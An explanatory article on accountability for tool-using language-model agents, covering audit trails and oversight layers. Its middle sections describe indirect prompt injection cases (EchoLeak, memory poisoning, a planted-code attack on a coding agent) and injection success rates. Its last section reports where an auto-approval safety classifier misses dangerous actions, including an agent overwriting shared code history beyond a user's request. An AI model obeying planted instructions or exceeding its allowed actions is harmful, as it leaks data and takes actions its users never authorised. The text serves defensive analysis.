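# Layered accountability for language models that call tools and act across systems

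## Layered accountability and its assumption that a person reviews each output

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation of it. Hospitals, banks and public offices use such models to summarise records, draft letters and answer questions. Several organisations usually contribute to a single answer. One company trains the model, another builds an application around it, and a third uses the application and has an employee read the output. Layered accountability means dividing responsibility for a deployed model among these parties. Each keeps certain records, runs certain controls, and has to explain what happened if its part goes wrong.

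Most layered accountability schemes were developed for text that a person reads before anything happens. Models now also send emails, change database entries and place orders themselves, sometimes in other organisations' systems. Whether the layers still work in these cases depends on what each one contributes, which in turn depends on what accountability is.

### An actor and a forum

Accountability has many definitions. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of it. Work on AI has mostly borrowed a narrower definition from public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, has to explain and justify its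 conduct to the forum, which might be a court, an auditor, a parliament or the actor's boss. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

Suppose a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank tells the regulator what happened, and the regulator questions the bank and then reaches a verdict. *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (2024) applies the same sequence of information, discussion and consequences to AI systems in general. Bovens insisted that consequences must at least be possible, since otherwise the bank would only be volunteering information. But he understood consequences broadly. An ombudsman with no power to punish can still be very good at securing redress.

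Transparency is not enough for accountability, because an organisation can publish information without any particular body examining it. A hospital that lists every model it has used on its website is transparent, but it becomes accountable only once a patient-safety board can summon it, ask why it kept a faulty version running, and act on the answer. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) reports the same view among those who follow Bovens, who hold that transparency and explanations are necessary for an accountable system but not sufficient.

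Liability is exposure to legal penalties or claims for damages, and it can exist without accountability, just as accountability can exist without it. For example, a company can pay a settlement without explaining what its system did, and a surgeon can fully explain a death to a review board that has no power to award damages. Usage varies, and *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) treats liability as part of accountability, which does no harm as long as nobody mistakes payment for an explanation.

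In Bovens's sense of accountability, an actor accounts to a forum after the fact, so somebody has to save the evidence before anyone knows that it will matter. *Accountability Capture* (2025) concludes that any kind of record-keeping can support accountability, provided the records help an actor give its account to a forum. Many of the mechanisms described below therefore consist of logs and documents, which are easy to overrate because they don't provide accountability without a forum.

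Cranefield and Oren think software agents could themselves take part in such exchanges. They sketch a fictional earthquake rescue in which a delivery robot explains a detour to its human operator, who then changes the rule that caused the delay. A person still does the judging in their story, and a supervisor holds that person to account. When organisations deploy language models today, only people and companies can face consequences for what the models do.

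### The four layers

The fullest statement of the layered approach is *LAAF*, a literature review by Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026). They searched five databases, found 4,512 records and kept 122 studies. They sorted the controls in those studies by distance from the model and consolidated them into a "Layered Accountability Architecture Framework". The layers differ in who would have to give a forum an explanation and which document they would use to support it.

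| Layer | Usual controls | Who answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provenance | Model card (the provider's published description of a model), training-data record, version number, evaluation reports | The model's provider, and anyone who trained it further |
| Application logic | Retrieval of source documents, filters on inputs and outputs, uncertainty scores, rules for declining to answer, logs | The application's developer and the deploying organisation |
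| Human oversight | Review of outputs, escalation to a named person, authority to override | The deploying organisation and the professional who reviews |
| Governance and redress | Allocation of roles, committees, audits, incident response, routes for complaint and correction | The deploying organisation as a corporate body |

Each layer can fail in its own way. A model card describes a release, but further training or a rewritten prompt may have changed the system since then. Filters check the surface of a text, so they let through false statements that break no policy. Reviewers fall into "ceremonial review", approving fluent text without testing it, especially when they have too much to read. A governance committee can meet regularly without ever changing a deployment decision.

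Chaturvedi and colleagues then name three properties that each layer needs. Traceability means someone can reconstruct a decision afterwards, whether a person or a program made it. Role clarity means every override, sign-off or configuration change can be traced to a named individual, rather than just to an institution such as the hospital. Continuous monitoring means the organisation keeps monitoring the system after launch and has decided in advance how to respond to problems. For instance, if reviewers suddenly start overriding twice as many answers as usual, the organisation should escalate the problem, and file an incident record if escalation does not resolve it.

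A hospital can order its own developers to change a filter, but it cannot order the company that trained the model to do anything, so the layers do not form a chain of command. The hospital can choose another model, negotiate its contract, or rely on any legal duties the provider has. Chaturvedi and colleagues think accountability most often fails in practice at this boundary between provider and deployer.

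They also found less evidence for the layers further from the model. Organisations routinely run retrieval and logging in production, but researchers have tested human oversight mostly in simulations and have rarely measured how often reviewers in real deployments override an output. Yet legal duties are most specific for oversight, one of the least tested layers, and for later monitoring. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires both for high-risk systems.

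The same caution applies to LAAF as a whole, which is best read as a careful inventory of recommendations. Its authors call it a synthesis of the literature, report no validation in deployment and do not claim that it works. Of the 122 studies they reviewed, they rated only 28 as high in quality and 23 as purely conceptual.

### Audits and audit trails

*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposed an earlier scheme that divides audits by what the auditor inspects. Governance audits cover the companies that design and release models, model audits cover a model after its initial training but before its release, and application audits cover the products that others build on it. The results of each audit inform the others. For example, if a model audit found that a model confuses similar drug names, an auditor of a hospital application would know to check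 for that error.

This scheme has no separate layer for the person who reads each output. That is partly an advantage, because an application audit can examine a system that places orders as well as one that writes summaries. But an audit examines a system as a whole, so it cannot stop an individual bad order. Mökander and colleagues specify what Bovens calls the account, but they leave for later the forum (who should conduct the audits) and the consequences (how to make sure that someone acts on the findings).

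*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes giving auditors an audit trail, which is a dated, tamper-evident record of events in a model's life. The trail runs from the choice of a base model through fine-tuning (further training on an organisation's own data), evaluation and deployment to incidents. It covers human decisions as well as technical ones, so when a committee approves a release or waives a control, the trail records who decided, why, and for which version.

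Small pieces of code attached to the training and deployment software write a log entry for each event, and managers can add their approvals through a command-line tool. Each entry carries a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its content and the previous entry's hash. If someone later edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches and the chain breaks at that point. A person who controlled the whole file could also recompute every later hash, which is one reason to add the cryptographic signatures and outside timestamps that Ojewale and colleagues suggest for stronger deployments. They have built a working version as a small open-source library but have not yet studied whether such a trail helps auditors or regulators do more.

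In the case of the bank and the unsuitable mortgage, one of the paper's two scenarios, investigators could use the trail to see which version was live on the day, which prompt template it used, who had approved it and under what conditions. They would still have to interpret the record to work out why the customer got bad advice, because the trail shows the order of events but not their causes.

However, it mainly records the lifecycle of the model and its configuration. The events that Ojewale and colleagues list include changes to the settings that govern which outside software a model may use. They also include requests to the model and its responses, which their library stores as hashes with the path and the response time. No listed event covers a single action that a model takes through such software. In their second scenario, an assistant drafts visit notes, and the clinicians check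 the text and place any orders themselves, so this omission would not have seemed a gap.

### From a clinical query to a clinical order

Chaturvedi and colleagues illustrate their four layers with an example in which a clinician asks for a summary of a patient's options for anticoagulation (drugs that prevent blood clots). At the provenance layer, records identify which model and version produced the answer and what its provider has disclosed about its risks. At the application layer, the software retrieves treatment guidelines, attaches a citation to each claim and an uncertainty score to the answer, and gives no judgment on one contraindication. A named clinician then reads the summary, strikes out one unsupported sentence and records the reason. The governance layer keeps that record. When a later audit finds that the software repeatedly gives no judgment on the same point, the hospital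 changes the configuration and documents the change. If the problem affected a patient, the hospital also provides a way to seek redress.

The review includes a separate worked example of the application layer. The software compares an answer with a body of guidelines and finds support for three of the answer's four claims, giving a score of 0.75. This is below the organisation's threshold of 0.85, so the software flags the answer and sends it to a reviewer. The organisation must be able to justify its choice of threshold, and the review calls for a written record of the reasons. Without a body of guidelines, the software can instead ask the model the same question ten times and measure how much the answers vary, but this method misses errors the model makes consistently.

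Accountability in this example depends on the clinician reading the summary. The software can flag uncertainty to her because she is there to review it. When she signs off the summary, the hospital has someone who saw the advice, had the authority to reject it and can explain why she didn't. Her review also takes place before the advice has any effect on the patient.

If the model can place the order itself, the clinician can type that the patient should start on a suitable anticoagulant and turn to her next patient. To carry this out, the model has to run as an agent, meaning a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, receives the result and continues towards a goal. Each action is a tool call, a structured request that outside software carries out. The code around the model, called the harness, builds the model's prompt, runs its tool calls and stores its history and memory. The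 model still produces only text, and the harness turns a line of that text into an order for a drug.

In this case the harness puts the clinician's instruction and parts of the patient's record into the prompt. The model responds with a tool call for the latest kidney results, and the harness fetches them and adds them to the history. The model's next tool call contains a drug, a dose and a patient number. The hospital's ordering system accepts it and returns a confirmation. The model then writes a sentence saying the order is in place, which is the first thing the clinician sees.

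Provenance is still partly useful, because the hospital can establish which model and version ran. But an investigator wants to know who caused an order, on whose instruction and with whose access rights, and a model card contains none of that.

The application layer fares worse because its checks are designed for text, and a tool call has no sentences to compare with a guideline. An order for the correct dose under the wrong patient number would pass any test of factual support. The developer can add checks for permitted doses or drug interactions, but somebody has to write those new rules for orders. A referral letter in the record might also contain planted instructions, which the model then follows as if the clinician had given them (indirect prompt injection).

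An audit trail with only the events that Ojewale and colleagues list would show that the hospital had switched on the ordering tool, who approved this, and that the model received a request that morning. To find the order itself, the investigator would have to go to the ordering system and match the two sets of records by hand. Ojewale and colleagues do ask that a trail link outputs to "decision points" wherever outputs influence later actions, but this assumes a decision point between the output and the action, and there is none when the agent acts directly on its own output.

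Human oversight no longer includes a clinician's review of the output before it is used. A pharmacist may still check the order before the drug is dispensed and would catch some errors. But the pharmacist would normally assume that a prescriber had considered whether the drug suited this patient, and nobody has. When the patient-safety board asks why the patient received it, the clinician can explain her instruction, the developer can explain the harness, and the provider can describe the model in general terms. These accounts may all be true, but they don't justify the order.

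The obvious fix is to add a confirmation button, so that the agent prepares the order and the clinician approves it. This works for a single order and restores the human review that the four layers assume. It gets harder when a task takes dozens of tool calls, because each check takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, compare a person hunting for errors in polished AI output to someone looking for discoloured pixels in a photograph. They also warn of arrangements in which a human carries the blance without being able to intervene meaningfully, such as a therapist who is supposed to take over from several chatbots whenever one of them raises an alarm. Their argument rests on analogy rather than measurement, but the concern is justified. If a clinician presses the button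 forty times a day, the hospital may have a named approver on record who exercised very little judgement.

Chaturvedi and colleagues write that LAAF assumes a human reviews a single output before anyone acts on it. This assumption fails for agents, which may complete an action before any point of review exists. They name three changes that agents would require: provenance has to attach to actions instead of text, pre-authorisation and action budgets have to replace output review, and the governance layer has to be able to roll back and interrupt actions. They describe these changes in a few lines and leave the extension itself to future research. None of them appears among the controls listed for the four layers, so the review's maturity ratings do not cover them. The proposal is reasonable, but there is no evidence for it so far.

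If provenance were attached to actions, the anticoagulant order would include a record of the clinician's instruction, the model version, the kidney results in the model's prompt, the exact tool call and the ordering system's reply. An investigator could then work back from the order, instead of having to work forward from the model as she does with existing records.

Pre-authorisation is advance permission for a defined class of actions. A hospital might let the agent renew existing prescriptions at an unchanged dose but not start new drugs. An action budget is a fixed limit on the calls, money, records or time an agent may use in one run, for example one patient's record and three orders. Both move human judgement earlier and make it more general, and accountability moves with it. Under output review, the board asks the clinician why she approved this order, but under pre-authorisation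 it has to ask whoever defined the permitted class why it included orders like this one, and that person may never have met the patient.

Interruption and rollback deal with errors that get past the other safeguards. To interrupt the model, someone must notice the error in time and be able to stop the harness between tool calls. Rollback depends on whether the system the model acted on can reverse the action. The hospital can cancel the drug order in its software until a nurse gives the first dose. After that, it can only treat the patient and perhaps pay compensation.

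## EchoLeak: instructions hidden in content the model reads

The referral letter with planted instructions in the hospital example exploits a weakness that researchers have also found in a widely used office product. In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, told Microsoft that a stranger could extract a company's internal data by emailing an employee who used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the completed fix to May. Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June under the name EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists the problem as CVE-2025-32711.

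Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. EchoLeak was a working demonstration against a real product. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites both scores and adds that Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

### An outside email beside internal data

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from the published research. The attacker has no account at the company and cannot query Copilot, but can email an employee. When the employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question about her work, Copilot searches the mail and files she is allowed to read and puts whatever looks relevant into one prompt. If the prompt includes the attacker's email, the model may follow the email's instructions, take sensitive details from the other documents and put them in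 a web address in its answer. The employee's program automatically requests that address when it displays the answer, which sends the data to the attacker.

Every access was permitted, since the employee had the right to read the files and Copilot was allowed to read them for her. The failure was at a trust boundary, the line in a system where material from a less trusted source should be checked before it can affect anything more trusted. The email's sender could not open any internal files, yet the email's text determined what happened to their contents. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes the researchers' objection that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data at all. Security engineers call a program that lets an outsider use its access rights in this way a confused deputy.

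Simon Willison's Weblog (2025) describes EchoLeak as another example of the danger of combining access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. Copilot could send data out only because of how its answers were displayed, whereas an agent that can send email or submit web forms has that ability by design.

Human review also comes too late here. By the time the employee reads Copilot's answer, her program has already sent the data, and at most she might notice what looks like a broken image.

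### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

The harness joins the developer's rules, the user's request and the retrieved email into one sequence of text, and the language model predicts a continuation from all of it. The model has no separate channels for commands and data. A database can have them, which lets it treat a customer's name as a name even if it looks like a command. Developers can put markers around the email and train the model to disregard instructions between them. This makes the model less likely to obey those instructions, but nothing in the model enforces the separation.

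Better markers would not remove the difficulty, because people often want an agent to act on what it reads. A user might reasonably ask an assistant to "deal with the requests in this email." Whether a sentence in the email counts as an instruction then depends on what the user meant and how far she trusts the sender, not just on its wording. Reddy and Gujral similarly note that software can check that a form field contains a valid date, but that no comparable rule exists for filtering free-form language.

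Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) concludes that prompt injection cannot be prevented in the general case, though developers are getting much better at blocking specific attacks. OpenAI has conceded that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

### The routes that tools add

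Copilot read mail and documents, but an agent also reads the result of every tool call it makes. A web page, a product review, a comment in a code file or a calendar invitation can carry an indirect prompt injection. Agents that operate a screen can also encounter text planted in images. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites experiments in which such agents clicked on adversarial pop-ups in most trials, although a person would have recognised and ignored them. Telling the agents to ignore pop-ups did not help.

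Tool descriptions are a less obvious route for hidden instructions. The harness loads a description of each tool into the prompt so that the model knows what the tool does. Whoever writes that description can include instructions to the model, which will read them even in a run where the agent never calls the tool. An organisation that installs a tool from an outside supplier is trusting the supplier's text as well as its code.

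Agents also read each other's messages. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026) points out that a malicious page can affect agents that never opened it if they work from another agent's summary or extracted data. The message looks like an ordinary report from another agent, and nothing in it connects it to the page unless the harness has recorded where the content came from.

Outsiders can influence system telemetry, the logs and measurements that software produces about its own running, because a server may log parts of any request it receives. Telemetry can therefore be unsafe even though it comes from inside the organisation. Shah and Kathrotia describe research in which crafted requests left misleading entries in telemetry, which led IT operations agents to compromise the systems they were supposed to maintain. Cleaning the telemetry according to its expected structure blocked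 those attacks without hurting normal performance. Such attacks should also worry auditors, because an investigator may later rely on the same entries as evidence.

### Memory that outlasts the task

An injection in a tool result normally stops affecting the agent when the run ends. But if the agent keeps a memory across runs, the injected text can reappear in a later task unrelated to its source.

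*Poison Once, Exploit Forever* (Zou, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies web agents that store a record of each task and retrieve it when a new task seems related. In the main example, a user asks an agent to buy a game controller cover, and one seller's product page contains hidden instructions. The agent makes the purchase as usual. Days later, the user asks it to look for good games on Reddit. The software retrieves the shopping record as a guide to the user's tastes, and the agent posts a favourable review of the seller's product, though the user never asked for one.

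The researchers built about 280 pairs of tasks on simulated shopping, forum and classified-advertising sites, with the second task in each pair on a different site from the first. They tested six models and counted an attack as successful if the agent carried out the planted action at any point in the second task. When the sites worked normally, the most effective attack succeeded 22.3 per cent of the time on GPT-5.2 and 4.6 per cent on the smaller GPT-5-mini. The researchers then made the sites malfunction by dropping clicks and garbling typed text, and used planted instructions that applied when the agent was struggling. The success rate on GPT-5-mini rose from 3.6 to 32.5 per cent.

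These figures measure only the second half of the attack, which is what an agent does once a poisoned record is in its memory. To compare models fairly, Zou and colleagues inserted the malicious text directly into the stored records. The agents also completed fewer than a fifth of their ordinary tasks in every condition, and their models are no longer the newest, so it is hard to know how the rates would carry over to a more capable agent.

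This weakness in permissions doesn't depend on the exact rates, though. Suppose the organisation restricts the agent to the shop during the first task and to Reddit during the second. The agent obeys both restrictions if it posts on Reddit during the second task, even though the instruction to post arrived during the first, when the agent could not have acted on it. Pre-authorisation therefore doesn't establish who prompted a permitted action.

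*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) describes an office version of this attack. A user gives an agent a document and asks a question about it, and the agent stores a rule hidden in the document. When the user later asks for a new calendar event, the agent adds an outsider's account as an attendee. The harm can occur long after the agent reads the document. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of attack, includes sequences of up to 60 sessions across four kinds of work, all sharing one memory. An investigator who examines only the session in which the harm occurred would miss the document.

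### A coding agent that ran planted code

*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes an August 2026 demonstration in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger went beyond leaking text and got Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run code he had planted. The agent was in a mode that replaces the user's confirmations with an automatic safety check. Rehberger built a website that resembled a small archive of notebook records, and an ordinary request to summarise the page set off the attack. The agent downloaded and unpacked a file, declined to run the unknown program inside, and wrote its own short script. When it ran the script, it also ran Rehberger's code. The attack worked in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of a small number of attempts. Because this was a researcher's test with no outside victim, it shows what an injected agent can do but doesn't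 measure how often criminals succeed.

An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic had run 72 injection scenarios ten times each on the same mode and recorded no successes. That result is compatible with Rehberger's because the firm measured resistance to its own scenarios, whereas he designed an attack around the way this particular agent solves problems. He also never told the model to do anything harmful, so an investigator would have found no suspicious command in the prompt. The evidence was in the files and in the order of the agent's steps.

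### How often injection succeeds

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, ran a public competition with several developers and the British and American government AI institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Each participant controlled one piece of content that an agent would read, such as an email or a code comment. An attack generally succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and left no sign of it in its final answer. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to check for urgent emails. A successful attack makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave the message out of an otherwise normal summary.

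Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3 per cent of attempts. The rate was higher for agents that called tools (4.8 per cent) than for those that operated a screen (3.1 per cent) or wrote code (2.5 per cent). Real attackers would usually do worse, because the participants could see the preceding conversation and knew which action they had to cause. But a low rate per attempt is less reassuring when attackers can easily make many attempts. Participants succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main competition, and successes against every model accumulated at a fairly steady pace.

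Newer models have since replaced most of those 13. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a safety report published with the model in July, includes a Gray Swan benchmark that allows up to fifteen attempts, and Schneier on Security quotes the results. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* covers later tests that Gray Swan ran and funded itself. OpenAI publishes the results of its own attacks, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports them for the three GPT-5.6 models. The available account for GPT-6 Sol is a news item, Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026).

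| Reported by | Measure | Results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Successful share of all attempts | Claude Opus 4.5: 0.5%; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 8.5% |
| Schneier on Security | Success within 15 attempts | Claude Opus 5: 2.0%; Muse Spark: 16.5%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 20.0% |
| iAfrica | Success within 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon: 2.3%; Nemotron 3.5 Super VL: 94.3% |
| TechRepublic | Average success of OpenAI's indirect attacks | GPT-5.6 Luna: 2.94%; Terra: 3.32%; Sol: 3.77% |
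| Cross | OpenAI's score for resisting indirect attacks | GPT-6 Sol: 97.13% |

The figures in the last column can't be used to rank models because they come from tests that measure success differently. GPT-5.6 Sol appears there with both 3.77 and 20 per cent, largely because the first is an average success rate and the second is the success rate when the attacker gets fifteen tries. In the Gray Swan benchmark, a single attempt on Sol succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of fifteen would succeed about 38 per cent of the time (1 − 0.969¹⁵). The measured 20 per cent suggests that some scenarios are much easier to break than others, so a deploying organisation needs to know which kind its own work resembles.

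Resistance to hidden instructions can depend as much on the setting as on the model. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but in a graphical interface attackers succeeded by the 200th attempt in 78.6 per cent of cases, or 57.1 per cent with added safeguards. Anthropic recorded no successful attack on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios.

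These improvements are real, but a model's resistance to known attacks is weak evidence that it will resist new ones. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) notes that fewer than 1 per cent of the attacks carried over from Gray Swan's competition now succeed against some recent Claude and Gemini models. The paper's own automated attackers still succeeded against the most robust models, and every model's resistance fell as the attackers became more capable.

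### Filters and user training

An input filter scans incoming text for planted instructions before the model reads it. Copilot had one, and EchoLeak got past it. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* recounts that in autumn 2025 researchers tested twelve popular defences with attacks adapted to each, and the attacks' success rates rose from nearly zero to over 90 per cent.

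Even so, added safeguards can prevent many attacks. Anthropic tested its browser extension against an adaptive attacker given 100 attempts in each environment. The success rate against Opus 4.5 was 8.0 per cent for the model alone, 7.6 per cent with the original safeguards and 1.4 per cent with improved ones. Anthropic says that a rate of 1 per cent is still a meaningful risk. A hospital could reasonably install such safeguards to reduce incidents, but it could not tell a patient-safety board that they make a planted instruction harmless.

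Filtering output is harder when the output is an action. Copilot's output controls removed outside links and restricted where the employee's program could load content from, and neither stopped EchoLeak. Those controls at least had something unusual to detect. When a hidden instruction causes an agent to mark an email as read, the tool call is identical to hundreds of legitimate ones. Rules about consequences are more useful here. For example, a rule against paying an account that the organisation has never used before works regardless of why the agent tries to pay it.

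Companies train staff to recognise suspicious emails and not to click on links in them. In the EchoLeak scenario, the employee clicks on nothing and does not need to open the email. She only asks a normal question of a product her employer gave her. She could check the agent's history of tool calls afterwards, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these histories too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. Training is better aimed at decisions people control, such as whether to connect an agent to a mailbox and the open web at the same time.

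### Restricting what untrusted text can influence

The alternative to filtering out malicious text is to assume that some will get through and to limit what any untrusted text can affect, whether or not it looks malicious.

Information flow control labels each piece of content for integrity (how far the organisation trusts its source) and confidentiality (who may see it). Anything the agent derives from several inputs takes the lowest integrity and the highest confidentiality among them. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy and allows or blocks the call. The wording of a planted instruction does not affect this check, because the code reads only the labels.

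FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft, applies this method to messages, tool arguments and tool results. A naive version would quickly leave an agent unable to act, because one untrusted web page in the prompt would lower the integrity of everything the model wrote afterwards. FIDES therefore lets the harness keep a tool result outside the prompt and give the model only a variable name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents.

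In the EchoLeak case, the outsider's email would be labeled low integrity and the internal files high confidentiality. An answer drawn from both would inherit both labels. A policy that forbids sending confidential content to outside addresses would block the automatic request, however the attacker had phrased the email. This works only if the harness treats that request as an action, which is easy to overlook when a program makes the request while displaying text.

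*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proposes CaMeL, a system that plans an agent's steps from the user's request alone, before it reads anything untrusted. Outside content can supply values for those steps but cannot add steps. If a clinician asks for a summary of a referral letter and a draft reply, a sentence planted in the letter might distort the summary, but it could not lead to a drug order, because the plan contains no ordering step.

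With this security, agents complete fewer tasks. An agent with a fixed plan cannot "do whatever the letter asks", and a labelled agent may have to stop when trusted and untrusted material are mixed. Shah and Kathrotia note that if software condenses a long history into one summary, a single untrusted item can cause the whole summary to be marked as untrusted. Summarising trusted and untrusted material separately avoids some of this loss.

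RTBAS, a related system reviewed by Shah and Kathrotia, prevented every targeted attack in AgentDojo, an older set of simulated agent tasks, with what they describe as a small loss of utility. This is encouraging but isn't a guarantee, because RTBAS uses models to judge which earlier content each step depends on, and Shah and Kathrotia warn that attackers can target models in that role. Checks that need no model are safer in this respect, though someone still has to write a policy that fits the work.

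These designs also do not ensure that untrusted content is true. A forged laboratory result can fill the right slot in a correct plan and still lead to the wrong dose. Stopping Rehberger's attack would also have required labels on files and running programs, because the harmful code never had to pass through the model's prompt.

### Showing that planted text caused an action

Suppose the hospital discovers an anticoagulant order that nobody meant to place, and then finds hidden instructions in the patient's referral letter. The letter might have caused the order, but so might an ambiguous instruction from the clinician or an error the model would have made without the letter. The patient-safety board needs a record that distinguishes these explanations, because different people would be responsible in each case.

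The investigator first needs the clinician's exact words and the full text of the model's prompt when it made the tool call. Ojewale and colleagues' audit-trail library would not be enough on its own, because nobody can recover a planted sentence from the hashes it stores.

The log also has to connect the content containing the hidden instruction to the action the model took. Source labels do this if the harness attaches them when a tool returns its result and carries them through to the action. The harness cannot rely on the text itself to identify its source. Shah and Kathrotia cite a replay study in which one planted line with a false source defeated a simple check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. If the agent stored the text in memory, an investigator needs the record of the session in which that happened, so the organisation has to keep that record for as long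 as the memory entry exists.

Another company may hold some of the evidence. ShadowLeak, a flaw similar to EchoLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the request carrying the stolen data came from the provider's systems, so the customer's own browser and computer logs might contain no trace of it. A hospital in that position would need the provider's records to investigate.

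Asking the agent why it placed the order is not a substitute because, as Dziemian and colleagues warn, a compromised model may invent a plausible explanation. A better test is to run the same model on the preserved prompt many times, with and without the letter, while the ordering tool is disconnected. One failed attempt to reproduce the order would prove little, because many of the competition's successful attacks did not work reliably when the researchers reran them on the same model. If the order appears in six runs out of ten with the letter and in none without it, the board has good evidence that the letter caused it. The comparison requires the original model version and settings. If the provider has withdrawn that version, the hospital can still prove that the letter was in the prompt, but not what difference it made.

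## Permission prompts in Claude Code: what happens to step-by-step review

A confirmation prompt would have given the clinician a chance to stop the unwanted anticoagulant order, but only if she read the prompt. Much of the evidence on whether people read such prompts comes from Claude Code, the coding agent that Rehberger attacked. Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In its original design, it asks for the user's approval before each command or file change.

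Permission prompts provide per-step review by letting a person refuse each risky action before Claude Code takes it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the drawback of approval fatigue, where users click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

### From asking every time to automatic approval

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a programmer who felt the prompts defeated the purpose of using an agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something." Claude Code gives users several ways to avoid them. A user can write an allow rule, which permits a type of command in advance. She can run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated area where its commands can do little damage, but then she has to configure each new capability. She can also turn the checks off altogether.

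Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) shows how common these workarounds had become by June. It reports that 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, that 5 per cent allowed any command, and that another 43 per cent allowed any program in a language such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send data, so such a rule permits almost everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off.

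Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, which was on during Rehberger's attack. In this mode, a language model acting as a classifier checks each proposed action before it runs, in place of the user. Auto mode began as an optional preview. In August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, but large organisations still had to opt in.

### How the classifier decides

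Many actions never reach the classifier. Auto mode always allows the agent to read and search files, and to edit files inside the current project, where the user can review the changes later. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier unless the user has a narrow rule that already permits them. Auto mode ignores very broad allow rules because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.

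The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved, and it removes tool results because they may contain planted instructions. Without those results, if a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job 123, the classifier can't check whether the agent found that number in a search or made it up.

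The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no check, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If that check flags an action, the classifier evaluates it again with step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic tested both versions on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error measured | Quick check alone | Full process |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
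| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The full process interrupts users far less often but lets dangerous actions through more often. The 17 per cent miss rate is the most relevant figure for ordinary work, but also the least certain. It comes from 9 misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9 and 30 per cent.

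In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed set of code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. It could also treat the approval of a similar action earlier in the session as covering the new one. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. The share of Apollo's synthetic attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

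After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it stops.

When a harmful command gets past the classifier in auto mode, no person has approved it. Anthropic wrote the classifier's general instructions, and the deploying organisation can define which systems it trusts, what to block and which exceptions to allow. A forum would therefore have to question Anthropic about the classifier, and the organisation about its settings and its decision to use auto mode for this kind of work.

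### Ceremonial and substantive review

According to Anthropic, users approved 93 per cent of permission prompts when it first described auto mode and 97 per cent by August. These figures suggest inattention but don't prove it, because most commands are harmless. If 99 in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent. Review is better judged by how the reviewer responds to dangerous requests. It is substantive if the danger would probably change her answer, and ceremonial if it wouldn't.

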